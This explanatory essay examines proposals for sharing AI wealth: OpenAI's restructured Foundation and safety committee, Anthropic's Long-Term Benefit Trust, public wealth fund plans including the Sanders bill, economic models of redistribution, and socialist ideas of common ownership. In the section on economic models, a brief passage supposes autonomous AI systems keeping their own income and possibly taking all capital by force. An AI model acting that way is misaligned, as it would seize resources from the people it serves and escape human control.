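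The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation also keeps its Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a model's release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and a second Foundation director had to leave that board within a year.

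California obtained much the same terms in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), along with annual public reports on the mission and regular meetings with OpenAI. Under the memorandum, the Foundation could lose control because its powers depend on a special class of shares, Class N, which its own board may decide to give up. The Foundation must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or to any major cut in its powers. That leaves the state time to investigate or go to court, but the memorandum doesn't give it a veto. On price, California relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially "fair or reasonable" to the nonprofit.

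Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Its main objection on control is that the Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. At the closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If they think mainly as company directors, the Foundation's power to replace the company's board is a weak check, since they would be replacing themselves. Other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit has also lost its right to govern AGI. Under the old terms, Microsoft had no rights to AGI technology, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it.

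The group also criticised the warrant, which will give the Foundation extra shares only if the share price rises tenfold. This gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed, even though its safety committee is supposed to be able to say no.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 supports his claim more than it undermines it, because Altman was back within days and most of the directors who had removed him left. OpenAI did not answer when the news outlet CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

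Elon Musk, who left the nonprofit's board in 2018, sued OpenAI over its move away from its original form. A jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict is weak evidence on whether the nonprofit received a fair price for its claim.

### Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's rival Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust has control rights and no income rights. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The newest trustee is a Harvard astrophysicist, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*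 (Kahn, 2026).

In early October 2026 the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, and shareholders filled the other three. One of the trust's seats was empty, which left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. The trust therefore had a majority only when all its seats were filled.

Anthropic then went public in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 17 November, describes a planned structure in which the trust would still elect most of the board. A company belonging to the seven founders would receive a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election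 of the remaining directors. Other employees would receive shares that vote only on limited matters.

The trust agreement was not public when loops examined the structure. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gave shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent, so loops inferred that any mechanism for dissolving the trust had to be in the agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October version of the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would run the company only once enough founders had left. On that reading, the trust limits outside investors much more than it limits the founders.

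The trust's special shares carry no right to income, so it has no profits to distribute. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' returns against the company's public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct, but a public benefit corporation doesn't have to give away any of its profits. The trust could appoint directors who favoured sharing the gains, but unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it would have no stake in those gains itself.

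### A broken promise or a fair trade?

Much of OpenAI's history fits the view that a promise by owners lasts only as long as they want it to. OpenAI warned in its 2019 announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". It first loosened the cap and then abolished it while a large investor was making its money conditional on the restructuring. The cap may also have disappeared just as it was starting to cost someone money, since at a valuation of $500 billion, anyone who had bought in at $5 billion or less and avoided dilution would have reached the hundredfold limit.

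Yet the investors could not have cancelled the cap alone. Returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, and its board approved the exchange unanimously after consulting independent financial advisers. The weakness was that the board representing humanity's interests included the company's chief executive. The attorneys general partly made up for this weakness. While they were reviewing the deal, the nonprofit's reported share rose and it kept its control rights, although OpenAI might have offered a larger share anyway. A Windfall Clause paid to a distributor with no ties to the firm would be harder for the firm to renegotiate in its own favour.

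The cap clearly failed as a lasting commitment. The public can't tell whether the nonprofit was also short-changed without knowing the size of the caps, the terms of the warrant and the profit forecasts that OpenAI gave investors. An independent valuation based on that information would support the view that the trade was fair if it valued the old claim at no more than the new shares and warrant. If the old claim was worth several times as much, the nonprofit's board sold it too cheaply, even if $130 billion looks like a large sum.

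The Foundation's later conduct will show how firmly the new promises hold. If it gave up its Class N shares, or accepted worse terms on the warrant because new investors asked for them, that would be strong evidence that such commitments last only until they become expensive. If the safety committee blocked a profitable release and the company accepted the decision, that would be evidence to the contrary. Spending the $25 billion would show that the stake can produce real benefits, but it would be a weaker test of the promises, since the Foundation could spend that much without ever opposing the company.

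## Public wealth funds that hold shares in AI companies

A public wealth fund would hold shares in AI companies on behalf of citizens and spend or pay out the returns. A government would appoint the fund's managers, whereas no public body chooses the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, which holds its shares for the benefit of humanity. Sam Altman, President Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have all backed versions of the idea, ranging from a voluntary gift of 5% of a company to a compulsory transfer of half.

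### Altman's equity fund and OpenAI's offer of 5%

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay from March 2021, Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Every company above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of its market value each year, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of the land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to all adult citizens. Assuming that American companies and land doubled in value within a decade, Altman estimated that each of 250 million adults would then receive about $13,500 a year.

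The 2026 proposals all offer far less, mainly because Altman's levy would also have covered land and large companies unrelated to AI. His levy was also annual, so a shareholder who gave up 2.5% of a holding each year would have given up half of it after about 28 years.

OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 with *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy proposals. One of them is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets", a stake in AI-driven growth, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. AI companies would supply part of the starting capital, and the fund would invest in them and in other businesses that use AI.

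In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Altman wanted every leading American lab to put the same share into a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) names Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants, none of which had commented publicly. The talks were very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and the shares might go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts that a 2025 law created for American children.

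At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% of the company is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each US resident. A fund that held this stake and paid out 5% of its value each year would send each resident about $6 a year.

The company's other shareholders would bear the cost. If OpenAI issued new shares for the purpose, the Foundation's 26% stake would shrink to 24.7%, a loss of about $11 billion. Roughly a quarter of the gift to Americans would therefore come from a charity that is supposed to benefit everyone in the world. The Next Web adds that nobody had settled what voting rights the government's shares would carry, or whether the Foundation's control rights would have to change.

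Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration, which had just delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Sebastian Mallaby raised a similar possibility in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the labs may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own weak profits. These motives would not make the shares worth less to the public, and a completed gift of shares is harder to take back than OpenAI's old cap on returns was. But the public would lose out if a 5% gift prevented a larger tax.

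Anthropic has suggested a public wealth fund but has not offered any shares. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes the company's proposal for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI", and the bill quotes the proposal's purpose, to "shape the sector's behavior and distribute AI-derived wealth more equitably". A fund would presumably need votes as well as dividends to shape the sector's behaviour. Axios reports that Anthropic has also supported capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed such accounts alongside a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains.

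### Trump's "partnership"

Trump called for a national wealth fund in an executive order of February 2025, but he didn't give AI as a reason. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* cites Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one. Instead, the administration has bought stakes in companies one at a time. The left-wing think tank People's Policy Project counts about $27 billion in stakes and loans across 29 companies. These include a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, whose shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026.

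On 5 June 2026 Trump extended the idea to AI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him on making Americans "a partnership in this revolution". *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but that Anthropic was not taking part. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports that he was still promoting the plan on 22 June.

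Trump gave no percentage and did not say who would hold the shares. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for the plan. The government acquired its Intel stake under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, and Axios expected that a deal with the AI labs would need a new act of Congress. By early December the administration appears to have taken no stake in any of the labs.

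### The Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would impose a one-time tax on every AI company with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. Each company would pay by issuing enough new shares to give the government 50% of its stock. A firm with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000. Ada, the nurse with one share in a robot maker, would keep her share, but her dividend would fall from $5 to $2.50 and she would have one vote in 2,000.

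The tax is called one-time because it applies once to existing shares. But whenever a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Otherwise it could gradually dilute the public's half.

The bill applies to companies that develop or sell AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, as well as to AI data centres, the chips and equipment inside them, and makers of advanced robots. People's Policy Project estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini business would together hand over more than $1 trillion of stock. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, puts the whole fund at $7 trillion at current valuations, so most of it would probably consist of shares in chipmakers, data-centre owners and other large technology businesses.

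Many of these companies also run other businesses, and the bill would make them split within 90 days. An AI company could not run, finance or own any other kind of business, and no company in another line of business could own it. Google would have to spin off Gemini. Read literally, the rule might also force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them. Five seats would go to people with backgrounds in labour, the management of large public funds, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. The other two would go to the chair and vice-chair. The Senate majority leader would draw up four of the lists of candidates and the Speaker of the House the other three, so one party could write them all, although Sanders's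 summary describes the lists as bipartisan. However, no more than four members could belong to the same party. Members would serve five years, and the president could dismiss them only for misconduct or failure to do the job.

The commission's five goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would elect as many company directors as its shares allowed. Those directors would have to pursue the goals even if this reduced the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would publish its votes every quarter, and it could not use its shares in competing companies to coordinate their conduct. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* quotes the senator's aim of giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no".

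With half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. In practice many shareholders don't vote, so the fund would usually win. It would also receive half of every class of stock. At OpenAI that would apparently include half of the Class N shares, which the Foundation uses to appoint the company's directors.

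A company could not easily avoid the tax by moving abroad. US tax law would still treat it as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of the new foreign company, or if its managers stayed mainly in the United States along with at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income. The bill makes an exception for a group that does substantial business in its new home country. A company that underpaid would owe 60% of its stock instead of 50%.

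Sanders introduced the bill, S. 4825, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. Roll Call thought it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and there is no public sign that it has advanced since. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders would then have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it.

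| Proposal | Share of each company | Votes | Compulsory? | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | 2.5% every year, from all large companies | Unspecified | Yes | Every adult citizen |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 5%, once | Unsettled | No | Citizens, through a fund or personal accounts |
| Anthropic | No figure | Implied | Unspecified | The public of each country with a fund |
| Trump, 2026 | No figure | Unspecified | Unspecified | The American public |
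| Sanders bill, 2026 | 50%, including later share issues | Yes, through the commission | Yes | US residents, through payments or public services |

### Where the cash would come from

The Sanders fund could pay out 5% of its average market value each year, less its running costs. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion before costs, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million US residents. If the same companies gave up only 5% of their stock, the fund would hold $700 billion and could pay $35 billion, or about $103 each.

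Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. $350 billion would be a large payout even for profitable firms. Private shareholders would own the other half of the stock and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, or 5% of their market value. A company whose shares cost 20 times its annual profit would have to distribute all of that profit, and one whose shares cost 40 times its profit could not sustain the dividend.

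Large American companies have recently paid annual dividends of little more than 1% of their market value. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $206 per resident. Companies also return cash to shareholders by buying back their own shares, but an owner who never sells gets a larger percentage of the company instead of cash.

The fund could make up the difference by selling shares if the law allowed it. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell, but the bill provides only that no payout "shall require the sale or other disposition" of its shares. This protects the fund if Congress wants more cash than the dividends supply, but it does not clearly stop the commission from choosing to sell. The bill also directs any "gain" from the shares into the fund, which suggests that its drafters expected some sales.

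If the fund sold 5% of its holdings each year to pay the full amount, its stake in each company would drop from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten. It would lose its power to block decisions almost immediately. As long as dividends are low, the bill's promise to pay $1,000 a year therefore conflicts with its promise of a permanent half of the votes.

Residents would also have no right to the $1,000. The bill only authorises Congress to spend the money, so Congress would have to pass a separate law each year to release it. Congress could choose direct payments, health care, education, housing or environmental protection, and anything it spent on the other four would leave less for direct payments.

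### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has had to make that choice for decades. The state began saving part of its oil revenue 50 years ago, and its Permanent Fund now holds more than $89 billion. It paid each resident $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Those payments look close to what Sanders promises, but Alaska's fund holds about $120,000 per resident, whereas $7 trillion comes to less than $21,000 per American. If Alaska paid out 5% of its fund in cash, each resident would get about $6,000. Residents got a sixth of that in 2025 because the legislature spends most of what it withdraws on the state budget.

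Norway's government puts its oil and gas revenue into a fund worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025. It pays no dividend to citizens, and as a rule spends only about 3% of the fund's value a year, through the ordinary budget. The fund invests only abroad, in small stakes in thousands of companies. People's Policy Project notes that Norway keeps its strategic holdings separate, including 67% of the energy company Equinor and 54% of the telecoms company Telenor. The think tank supports the Sanders plan, but considers the plan closer to these strategic holdings than to Norway's wealth fund.

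DeHaven objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the government already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. Sanders answers that the public has a prior claim because AI was made from humanity's collective knowledge. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron 2026) raises a related objection, that technology companies differ too much from the industries that usually finance such funds.

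The funds also differ in risk. Norway and Alaska put income from one industry into a wide range of investments, so that citizens depend less on oil. The Sanders fund would hold only shares in AI companies. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would not have paid for the shares, but if they lost half their value, the annual payment would fall from $1,030 to about $515.

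Concentrating a fund in AI companies can also be useful, because people who fear losing their jobs to AI need an income that rises when AI does well, and shares in these companies might provide it. If AI did poorly, the payments would be small, but most people would still have their wages. In 2026, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood similarly described broadly held shares in AI companies as insurance against an uncertain future. The insurance would fail if competition made AI cheap and the profits went to the businesses that use it. OpenAI's plan to invest in those businesses too would protect people better in that case.

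### What economic models find

Growiec and colleagues compared shared ownership with other ways to redistribute income in an economy transformed by AI. They considered cases in which AI remains a tool, can do every essential task, or does some essential tasks alone while people still have to do the rest. In the last case, workers move into the remaining tasks, where their labour is scarce and well paid. Inequality may rise for a long time, but labour keeps a stable share of income in the end.

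They also considered a future in which autonomous AI systems keep the income they earn and build an economy of their own. For ordinary people in a country behind the technological frontier, the result would be the same as if foreigners owned the machines, because the income leaves their economy either way. A fund that held only domestic companies would not recover it. If AI systems took all the capital by force, no redistribution policy would matter.

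Growiec and colleagues then asked how each policy would affect inequality in what people own and in what they have to spend:

| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital (a stake in capital for everyone) | Falls | Falls |
| Tax on capital, computers or robots, shared equally | Unchanged | Falls |
| Sale of permits to build computers and robots, shared equally | Unchanged | Falls |
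| Tax on energy, land or consumption, shared equally | Unchanged | Falls somewhat |
| Tax on the use of AI software, shared equally | Unchanged | Unchanged in the long run |

A basic income with no specified source of funding has almost no effect on measured inequality. Permits give owners less chance to hide profits than a tax does, because the state collects the money before anyone builds the robots. A tax on AI software may at first reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, because AI ownership is so concentrated. It later stops working because software becomes abundant and its share of income falls towards zero, while the owners of computers and robots collect nearly all income.

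If Growiec and colleagues are right, a fund that held 5% of a few AI labs would eventually give the public a share in the wrong part of the economy. The Sanders fund would do better because it would also own half of the data-centre and robot companies, but it would still own no share of the factories, farms and warehouses that buy the robots.

The size of the public stake also affects inequality. Once machines do all the work, income inequality in the model is proportional to (1 − τ)², where τ is the share of capital income that is taxed and distributed equally. A 50% share cuts inequality by 75%, whereas a 5% share cuts it by only about 10%.

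Suppose that after automation, a public fund in the hypothetical economy of 100 people acquires part of the capital and divides its income equally among them.

| Fund's share of capital | Income of each non-owner | Income of each owner | Owner's income as a multiple of a non-owner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 28.65 | 191 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 27.37 | 94 |
| 16% | 0.61 | 24.55 | 41 |
| 50% | 1.58 | 15.83 | 10 |

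With a 5% share, non-owners have less than half their old wage of 0.6. A share of about 16% brings them back to 0.6, and a 50% share gives them more than two and a half times as much. But these figures apply only if the fund owns a share of all capital. If AI companies earned only a third of all capital income, a 50% stake in them would bring non-owners to about 0.63, and a 5% stake to 0.2.

Growiec and colleagues would not let people sell their stakes or build up larger ones. They favour shared capital over a capital tax partly because they expect owners to have less opportunity to dodge shared ownership or lobby against it, but they call that prediction speculative. Their model leaves out how investors would respond to these policies. Korinek and Lockwood, whose work they summarise, recommend taxes on consumption while labour's share of income is falling, because such taxes discourage investment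 less. Taxes on capital would become necessary later, if AI systems used large amounts of output that no person consumed.

### Investment and relocation

Investors may put less money into AI if they expect to lose half their stake. For example, an investor might pay $10 million for 10% of a start-up that has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $2 billion. That stake is worth $20 million on average, but only $10 million if the start-up would have to hand over half its stock on reaching $200 million in AI sales. The investor would then have no reason to take the risk. A start-up would also have a strong reason to keep its AI sales just below $200 million, where it would owe nothing.

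Defenders of the bill can reply that a one-time tax on existing shares would leave past investments, such as data centres, in operation. A company that financed a new project from its own profits would have the same incentives as before, because the fund would pay half the cost and receive half the gain. Korinek and Lockwood likewise argue that spreading the ownership of AI companies could avoid heavy capital taxes, which discourage investment every year.

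The rule on later share issues weakens this reply. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company sells $10 billion of new shares to pay for a data centre. Under the rule, it must also give the fund $10 billion of new shares for free. If the data centre is worth exactly what it cost, the company is now worth $110 billion, of which $20 billion belongs to the new shares. The old shares have fallen from $100 billion to $90 billion, so the private owners' half has lost $5 billion. The private owners break even only if the data centre is worth twice its cost.

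Companies could avoid this by borrowing, since the bill taxes only shares. Profitable chipmakers could also use their profits. Loss-making labs are less able to do either, so the rule would be hardest on the companies that depend most on new investors. A later version of the bill could exempt shares sold for cash, but the public's stake would then shrink with each funding round. A single gift of 5% avoids the problem because it does not tax later share issues.

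The bill's rule on moving abroad covers only existing companies that change their legal home, so it would not stop a founder from starting the next lab in another country or investors from backing it. Growiec and colleagues think shared ownership would work better if countries coordinated. They also mention a 2025 proposal by M. B. Garman, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, to base each company's contribution on its sales in the country. A lab that moved to Singapore would then owe as much as before on its sales to Americans, and could owe less only by selling less to them.

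### Political favouritism

A government that owns AI companies may protect them. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that the government would gain major control over the firms and a reason to make sure they never failed. The bill bars the fund from rescuing an insolvent AI company, but Congress could still use other money. DeHaven adds that the government already buys from, taxes and investigates these companies, and he doubts that it could stay neutral if it also owned part of them.

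A government stake in one lab might also look like official approval. David Sherman of the cloud network io.net told Axios that such a stake would hurt competition between the labs. Altman's suggestion that all the leading labs contribute equally would solve part of this problem, but a smaller rival outside the fund would still face competitors that the government profits from.

Other critics worry about who would cast the government's votes. The think tank People's Policy Project quotes the economist Dean Baker, who asked why any progressive would want to give Trump more power over business. It replied that Trump already makes private companies do what he wants even when the government holds no shares in them, as when he shut down Anthropic's Fable model. By its account, he has done little with the companies the government does own. In his first term he stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority,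 a public power company, from outsourcing some IT jobs, and more recently he used a special share in U.S. Steel to keep a plant in Illinois open.

These examples show that private ownership is weak protection against a determined president, but public ownership could still add danger. People's Policy Project itself argues that ownership gives a government finer and faster control than regulation, and a president could use that control to punish a critic as easily as to save a steel plant. A president who wants to influence public opinion would also gain much more from controlling a company whose chatbot answers millions of people's questions than from controlling a power company.

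The commission's fixed terms, published votes and limit on members from one party would make abuse harder, but the president and the leaders of Congress would still choose its members. Non-voting shares would remove most of the risk and pay the same dividends, but the public could not use them to stop a company from doing something harmful, which is half of what Sanders wants the fund for.

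## Common ownership in socialist thought and the dispute over nationalising AI

A bill from Bernie Sanders, a self-described democratic socialist, would put half of every large AI company under public ownership and leave the other half with private shareholders. Socialists disagree about whether this would bring the industry any closer to socialism, partly because they differ over how far to trust the American government, and partly because they have argued since the nineteenth century about what common ownership means.

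### Marx on ownership and distribution

In *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his 1875 notes on a draft programme for a new German workers' party, Karl Marx wrote of a society based on "common ownership of the means of production". The means of production are the land, buildings, machines and materials that people need to make things. The draft demanded a "fair distribution of the proceeds of labor". Marx objected that employers thought the existing distribution was fair, that socialists disagreed about what was fair, and that the party should have started with ownership of the means of production instead of distribution.

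Marx thought that the way a society distributes consumer goods depends on who owns the means of production. If a few people own the land and machines, everyone else can work, and therefore live, only with the owners' permission, so owners automatically receive high incomes and workers low ones. If the workers owned the means of production together, the distribution would be different. Marx called it "vulgar socialism" to treat distribution as separate from production, and he would presumably have said the same of the Windfall Clause.

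The claim is too strong as he put it. In the hypothetical economy of 100 people, a tax could give everyone an income of 3 while ten people still owned all the machines. Governments in developed capitalist countries do something similar on a smaller scale, taxing and allocating between a quarter and a half of everything produced (Wright 2004, *Taking the Social in Socialism Seriously*). But such a tax would leave the ten owners deciding what the machines make, and Marx cared about that as well as about incomes.

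Marx also described how a society with common ownership would at first divide what it produced. It would set some aside to replace and add to its machines, to insure against accidents, and to provide for administration, schools, health care and people unable to work. Workers would receive the rest in proportion to their hours. For example, if the common funds took 40% of all labour, someone who worked 40 hours would get a certificate for 24 and could exchange it for goods that took 24 hours to make.

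He thought this rule was flawed because it would favour the strong over the weak and single people over parents. Much later, when production had grown and people worked because they wanted to, society could give to each "according to his needs". Automation would force the change sooner, because if machines did nearly all the work, most people would earn no certificates and would have to live from the fund for those unable to work.

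### Machines and free time

Marx wrote about automation in an 1858 notebook later called *The Fragment on Machines*. He expected workers to stop making things themselves and become the "watchman and regulator" of an automatic process. Output would then depend less on hours worked than on society's accumulated knowledge, which he called the "general intellect".

Marx blamed the machine's owner, not the machine, when machinery didn't shorten the working day. Suppose a weaver works twelve hours, producing the value of her wage in the first six and the owner's profit in the other six. A new loom doubles her output per hour, so she now earns her wage in three hours. If the owner keeps the day at twelve hours, the other nine go to profit. If the weavers owned the loom, they could make as much cloth as before in six hours and go home. Marx quoted an anonymous pamphlet of 1821 that called a nation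 truly wealthy when its people worked six hours instead of twelve. He wrote that free time would grow for everyone once the workers had taken over their own surplus labour.

Marx also argued that machinery would still be useful if it stopped being capital. A loom works just as well when the weavers own it as when a company does. Many socialists who want to take over AI rely on this argument, while those who want to resist AI altogether reject it.

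Marx assumed that people would still supervise the machines and called their labour "indispensable" even in its reduced role, but AI might do the supervising too. The passage also may not represent his settled view. Martin Spence's *Marx against Marx* (2019) finds it out of step with the rest of Marx's thought and notes that the term "general intellect" appears nowhere else in Marx's work.

### What the post-work writers demand

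The hope that machines could free people from work returned in the 2010s. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argued for a society beyond capitalism. A review in The Pensive Quill (2016) lists their four demands as full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. In a 2017 talk, *Towards a Post-Work World*, Srnicek asked more specifically for a three-day weekend and "an ethic of play".

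None of these demands would transfer ownership. They concern people's income, their working hours, how they produce goods and what they think of work. A government could fund a basic income by taxing privately owned companies, so the heads of AI companies can support one too.

Srnicek (2018), in *Technology, capitalism, and the future of the left*, said that the book had made a Marxist case for basic income as a tool for the working class, whereas earlier cases had been liberal or right-wing. A cleaner who can live without her wage can turn down a bad job or stay on strike for longer. But this gives her power only while someone needs a person to do the cleaning. If the demand for full automation were met, the owners would lose nothing if she refused to work. The programme therefore suits a partly automated economy better than a fully automated one, unless ownership also changes.

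Aaron Bastani, a British journalist, went further towards common ownership in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). He expects automation, solar power and biotechnology to make most goods so cheap that scarcity ends. He prefers free public services, including housing, transport, health care and education, to a basic income. He also wants local governments to buy from worker-owned firms, a network of public banks to lend to those firms, and the outsourcing of public work to end. These proposals cover ownership as well as what people receive, but they would change who owns a city's catering firms and banks sooner than who owns a company like OpenAI.

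### Four forms of ownership

Socialists have proposed several legal forms for common ownership, but none guarantees that the whole community will both make the decisions and share the income.

| Form | Who decides | Who receives the income | Do firms still pursue profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Ministers or the officials they appoint | The treasury, which can spend it or pay it out | If the government tells them to |
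| Worker cooperative | The members, usually with one vote each | The members | Yes, at least enough to survive in the market |
| Equal citizen shareholding | Managers, watched by banks and shareholders | Every adult, through dividends | Yes |
| Purpose trust | Trustees | The cause named in the trust deed | Only as far as the purpose requires |

Michael Harrington, who founded the Democratic Socialists of America, used to say that "any idiot can nationalize a company" and that the real question was whether he could socialise it. Harold Meyerson of *The American Prospect* recalled the line in 2026 to distinguish Sanders's plan from Donald Trump's.

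Wright, an American sociologist, turned the same distinction into a definition based on who has the power to decide how a society uses its resources. A society is capitalist if owners of capital decide, and statist if state officials decide. It is socialist only if people decide through associations they form themselves, such as unions, parties and community groups, and if those associations are democratic and economic power is spread equally. State ownership can still be socialist if workers control their party, the party controls the state, and the state controls the economy. Wright thought that social democratic Sweden had achieved some of this. In the Soviet Union, the party began to control the workers instead.

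A state can build its own AI instead of taking over a company. Berkman Klein Center's *Bernie Sanders’ AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026) describes a proposal by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who share Bernie Sanders's aims but not his method. They want federal or state governments to set up an "AI Public Option", meaning models that public institutions develop and run under democratic control. Nobody would have to surrender shares, and the public models would not answer to private shareholders. But private labs would continue to operate as they do now, and the public would receive none of their profits.

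**Worker cooperatives.** In a cooperative the staff own the firm, elect its managers and share its surplus. Tortorici and Scholz (2026), in *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires*, see cooperatives as a way to build economic power without first winning control of the state. Their examples include a car-parts factory near Florence, where the union occupied the site after more than 400 layoffs in 2021 and then tried to restart production as a cooperative. Scholz also wants to apply the idea to AI. He and Mark Esposito, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), argue that workers, communities, cooperatives and public institutions must take back the infrastructure "layer by layer, from the earth to the cloud".

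Tortorici and Scholz acknowledge that some cooperatives hire large numbers of workers who have no vote, some support conservative parties, and competition pushes many to behave like ordinary companies. Economists add that cooperatives may invest too little, because a member who retires in two years gains nothing from a machine that takes ten years to pay for itself, since she has no share to sell when she leaves. ZNetwork's *We Can Craft a Workable Workplace Democracy for a Socialist Future* proposes that public banks share the cost and risk of such investments.

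AI labs have so few workers that worker ownership of one would hardly be common ownership. If 5,000 employees jointly owned a lab worth $500 billion, each would own $100 million of it, and the millions of people whose jobs it replaced would own nothing. Marx wasn't satisfied with scattered cooperatives either. In a passage quoted in Winn's *Korsch on Marx on Gotha on Co-operatives*, he distinguished cooperative production across the whole society from cooperative societies founded with state aid.

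The economist John Roemer worked out the most detailed version of equal citizen shareholding, often called coupon socialism, in *A Future for Socialism* (1994) and *Equal Shares* (1996). People would buy goods with dollars and shares with coupons, and could not exchange one currency for the other.

Suppose a country has a million adults and all its company shares are worth a billion coupons. Ada, the nurse, receives 1,000 coupons when she comes of age. She might spend 600 on shares in a robot maker and 400 on a mutual fund. Her shares pay dividends in dollars and give her votes. She can sell them for coupons and buy others, but she can't sell them for dollars or give them away, so a rich surgeon can't buy her out. When she dies, her shares and unspent coupons return to the state, which passes them to the next generation. Wright (1999), in *Real Utopian Proposals for Reducing Income and Wealth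 Inequality*, contrasts these rules with the coupon schemes that former communist countries used to privatise their industries. People there could sell what they received, and most soon had no shares.

The central bank would supply the dollars a firm needs to build a factory. If the robot maker issued new shares for 5 million coupons and the bank paid $10 per coupon, the firm would get $50 million. The bank could steer investment by paying, say, $12 per coupon for medical robots and $8 for advertising software. Firms could also borrow from public banks. Small firms would stay private until they reached a certain size, when the government would buy out their owners.

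Firms would still try to maximise profit, but Roemer expected equal ownership to change what citizens let them do. Suppose a factory in the 100-person economy could raise its profit by 100 through pollution that does each person harm worth 3. An owner with a tenth of the shares gains 10 and loses 3, so he favours the pollution. If everyone holds an equal share, each person gains 1 and loses 3, so they vote for a law against it. The same reasoning might apply to a lab that could profit from releasing a dangerous model early.

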